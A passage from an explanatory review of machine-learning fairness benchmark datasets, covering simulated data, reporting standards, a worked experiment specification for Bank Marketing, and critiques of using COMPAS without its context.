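FHIBE is better suited to testing a finished model than to the experiments researchers run on CelebA, which need many training images. It is also too small for comparing narrow subgroups, because there is a median of only nine images for each of the 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone.

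### Simulated data

Researchers can also generate data with a bias they have chosen, so they know the right answer. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used a program called BiasOnDemand to create six versions of an artificial dataset, trying different settings until the fairness metrics showed strong bias. This is a sensible way to stress-test methods, but it doesn't show how often real data resemble these datasets. Someone promoting a new method could also try settings until that method performed best. Publishing results for a range of settings would make this harder.

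*Melange* (2026) provides 126,400 artificial pictures of 12,640 scenarios, covering seven demographic categories, to test models that handle both images and text. Such pictures are far cheaper than FHIBE's photographs, but an image generator can add its own stereotypes. Xiang and colleagues argue that artificial data miss the nuances of real settings.

### What a paper should state

The first step in using the old datasets more carefully is to report exactly what was done, which many papers fail to do. The table lists the most important details to report for each dataset.

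| | Adult | Bank Marketing | Bias in Bios | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Original files or the reconstruction with incomes in dollars | Which of the four files | Source of the copy and number of biographies | Original or cropped images; original or corrected labels |
| Rows dropped | People with missing values | Clients with "unknown" entries | Any sampling or balancing | Any unusable or duplicate images |
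| Sensitive attribute | How race or age is grouped | Age cut-offs, including where people exactly on the line go | Gender inferred from pronouns | "Male" as judged by annotators |
| Label | Income cut-off | Signing up; whether call length is a feature | Which occupations; whether the text is scrubbed | Which attribute |
| Split | Random, or by state if using folktables | Random or by date | Share of each occupation in each part | Official split, or another that keeps each person's images together |

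Papers should also state how many settings they tried for each method, including the ordinary model, and how they chose among them.

Larger test sets would also make comparisons more trustworthy. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) tests on half of each dataset, while many papers test on a fifth. In the Bank Marketing file with 41,188 rows, half would contain about 340 subscribers who are under 25 or over 60, and a fifth would contain about 140. If a model identified 60% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about 5 percentage points with the larger test set and 8 with the smaller.

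Comparisons would also be more trustworthy if the training were repeated. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models could have very different error rates for the same groups. Combining many models usually removed most of the unfairness, and on COMPAS it left a gap in false positive rates of only about 2 to 3 points. If a paper compares only a few individual models, the differences it finds may therefore be due to chance.

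Elzayn and Goldin give several of the necessary details. They name AIF360 as their source and say they dropped incomplete rows and left the sensitive attribute out of the features. But AIF360 has two loaders for Bank Marketing, so naming the toolkit isn't enough to identify the data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet for each fairness method that includes the datasets used to test it and whether it guarantees a chosen level of fairness.

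The evidence for better reporting is indirect, because nobody has shown that rankings become more stable when papers give more detail. In FairGround, Simson and colleagues found unstable rankings even after preparing every dataset by documented rules. Better reporting shows readers which results they can compare, but it doesn't make a result hold on other data.

### An example for Bank Marketing

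Here is a complete specification for an experiment on Bank Marketing.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | If a bank phones only the clients a model selects, can a fairness method help it reach the same share of willing clients in each age group? |
| Version | The UCI repository's bank-additional-full file, with 41,188 rows and 20 features |
| Rows dropped | None; "unknown" is its own category |
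| Features | 18, leaving out call length and age; job stays, although it is a proxy for age |
| Sensitive attribute | Age 25 to 60 inclusive, compared with under 25 or over 60; separate results for the under-25s and the over-60s |
| Label | Positive if the client signed up for the deposit (11.3% did) |
| Splits | Five equal parts with the same mix of ages and labels; each part is the test set once, with three for training and one for tuning; 10 repeats with random seeds 0 to 9; the same splits for every method |
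| Test over time | Train and tune on clients last contacted in January–August, test on September–December |
| Methods | Gradient-boosted trees alone, then with reweighing, ExpGrad or threshold adjustment; a program that predicts "no" for everyone |
| Tuning | 100 random settings per method, including the trees alone; choose the settings and cut-offs with the highest balanced accuracy on the tuning data |
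| Fairness limit | For the three fairness methods, a TPR gap of at most 5 points on the tuning data; if no setting achieves this, the one with the smallest gap |
| Results | Balanced accuracy; the TPR gap with its sign (under 25 or over 60, minus 25 to 60); each group's true positive rate, false positive rate, precision and share phoned |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for each method's difference from the trees alone, from 2,000 random resamples of the clients; variation between the 10 repeats shown separately |
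| Materials | Code, software versions and every prediction |

Other researchers might reasonably include age as a feature or set a different fairness limit. If the predictions are published, they could also calculate a different metric without retraining the models.

The specification also shows how precise the results can be. Only about 700 of the subscribers are under 25 or over 60, so even testing all of them would leave a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points on their true positive rate. Comparing methods on the same clients would help, but it still might not distinguish two methods that differ by one percentage point.

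### The case for keeping the old datasets

One reason to keep using the old datasets is continuity with earlier research. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts that COMPAS has serious problems but uses it because the paper's method improves on one already tested on it. The paper presents the results only as a technical comparison. Chen and colleagues also reused 44 tasks from earlier work, each combining a dataset, one or more sensitive attributes and a type of model.

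Using the same dataset as earlier papers matters less when researchers can rerun the older methods on new data, which toolkits such as AIF360 make fairly easy. It also helps only if the papers being compared use the same rows and definitions.

The old datasets are also cheap to use, though CelebA needs more computing power than the others.

These datasets are also useful for finding faulty code, because many results on them are already known. If a program finds the wrong base rates for men and women in Adult, it has probably misread the file. If it reports 99% accuracy, far above the usual 85% or so, the features probably include the label. These checks work even if the prediction task is unrealistic.

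### Benchmarks without context

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that benchmarks mislead when they are cut off from their context. It discusses COMPAS and similar data from tools that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. Arrests are an unreliable record of crime because police watch some places more closely than others. People miss court because of work or transport problems as well as to escape justice. Even if the labels were perfect, a fairer risk score might not lead to fairer decisions, because judges can ignore it.

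Researchers who don't know this background can get basic facts backwards. One of the paper's authors reviewed several manuscripts that treated a "high risk" prediction as good for the defendant because it was the positive label. Papers on Bank Marketing make a similar mistake when they assume that a sales call is a benefit.

Bao and colleagues also explain why such habits last. Researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment that reviewers request, so they choose data they can download immediately. Leaving out a familiar dataset can also get a paper rejected. Bao and colleagues advise against using criminal-justice data to demonstrate general fairness methods, and ask reviewers to encourage well-designed simulations instead. They accept some research on such data, but want computer scientists to work with people who know criminal justice.

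The four datasets are less likely than COMPAS to mislead policymakers, since courts and employers are unlikely to act on results from tasks such as predicting blond hair in CelebA. The concern about labels still applies, since neither Adult nor Bias in Bios records hiring decisions. That concern matters little when a researcher uses Adult to check code or reproduce an earlier result, but it matters a lot when a paper presents the same numbers as evidence that a method would make hiring fairer.
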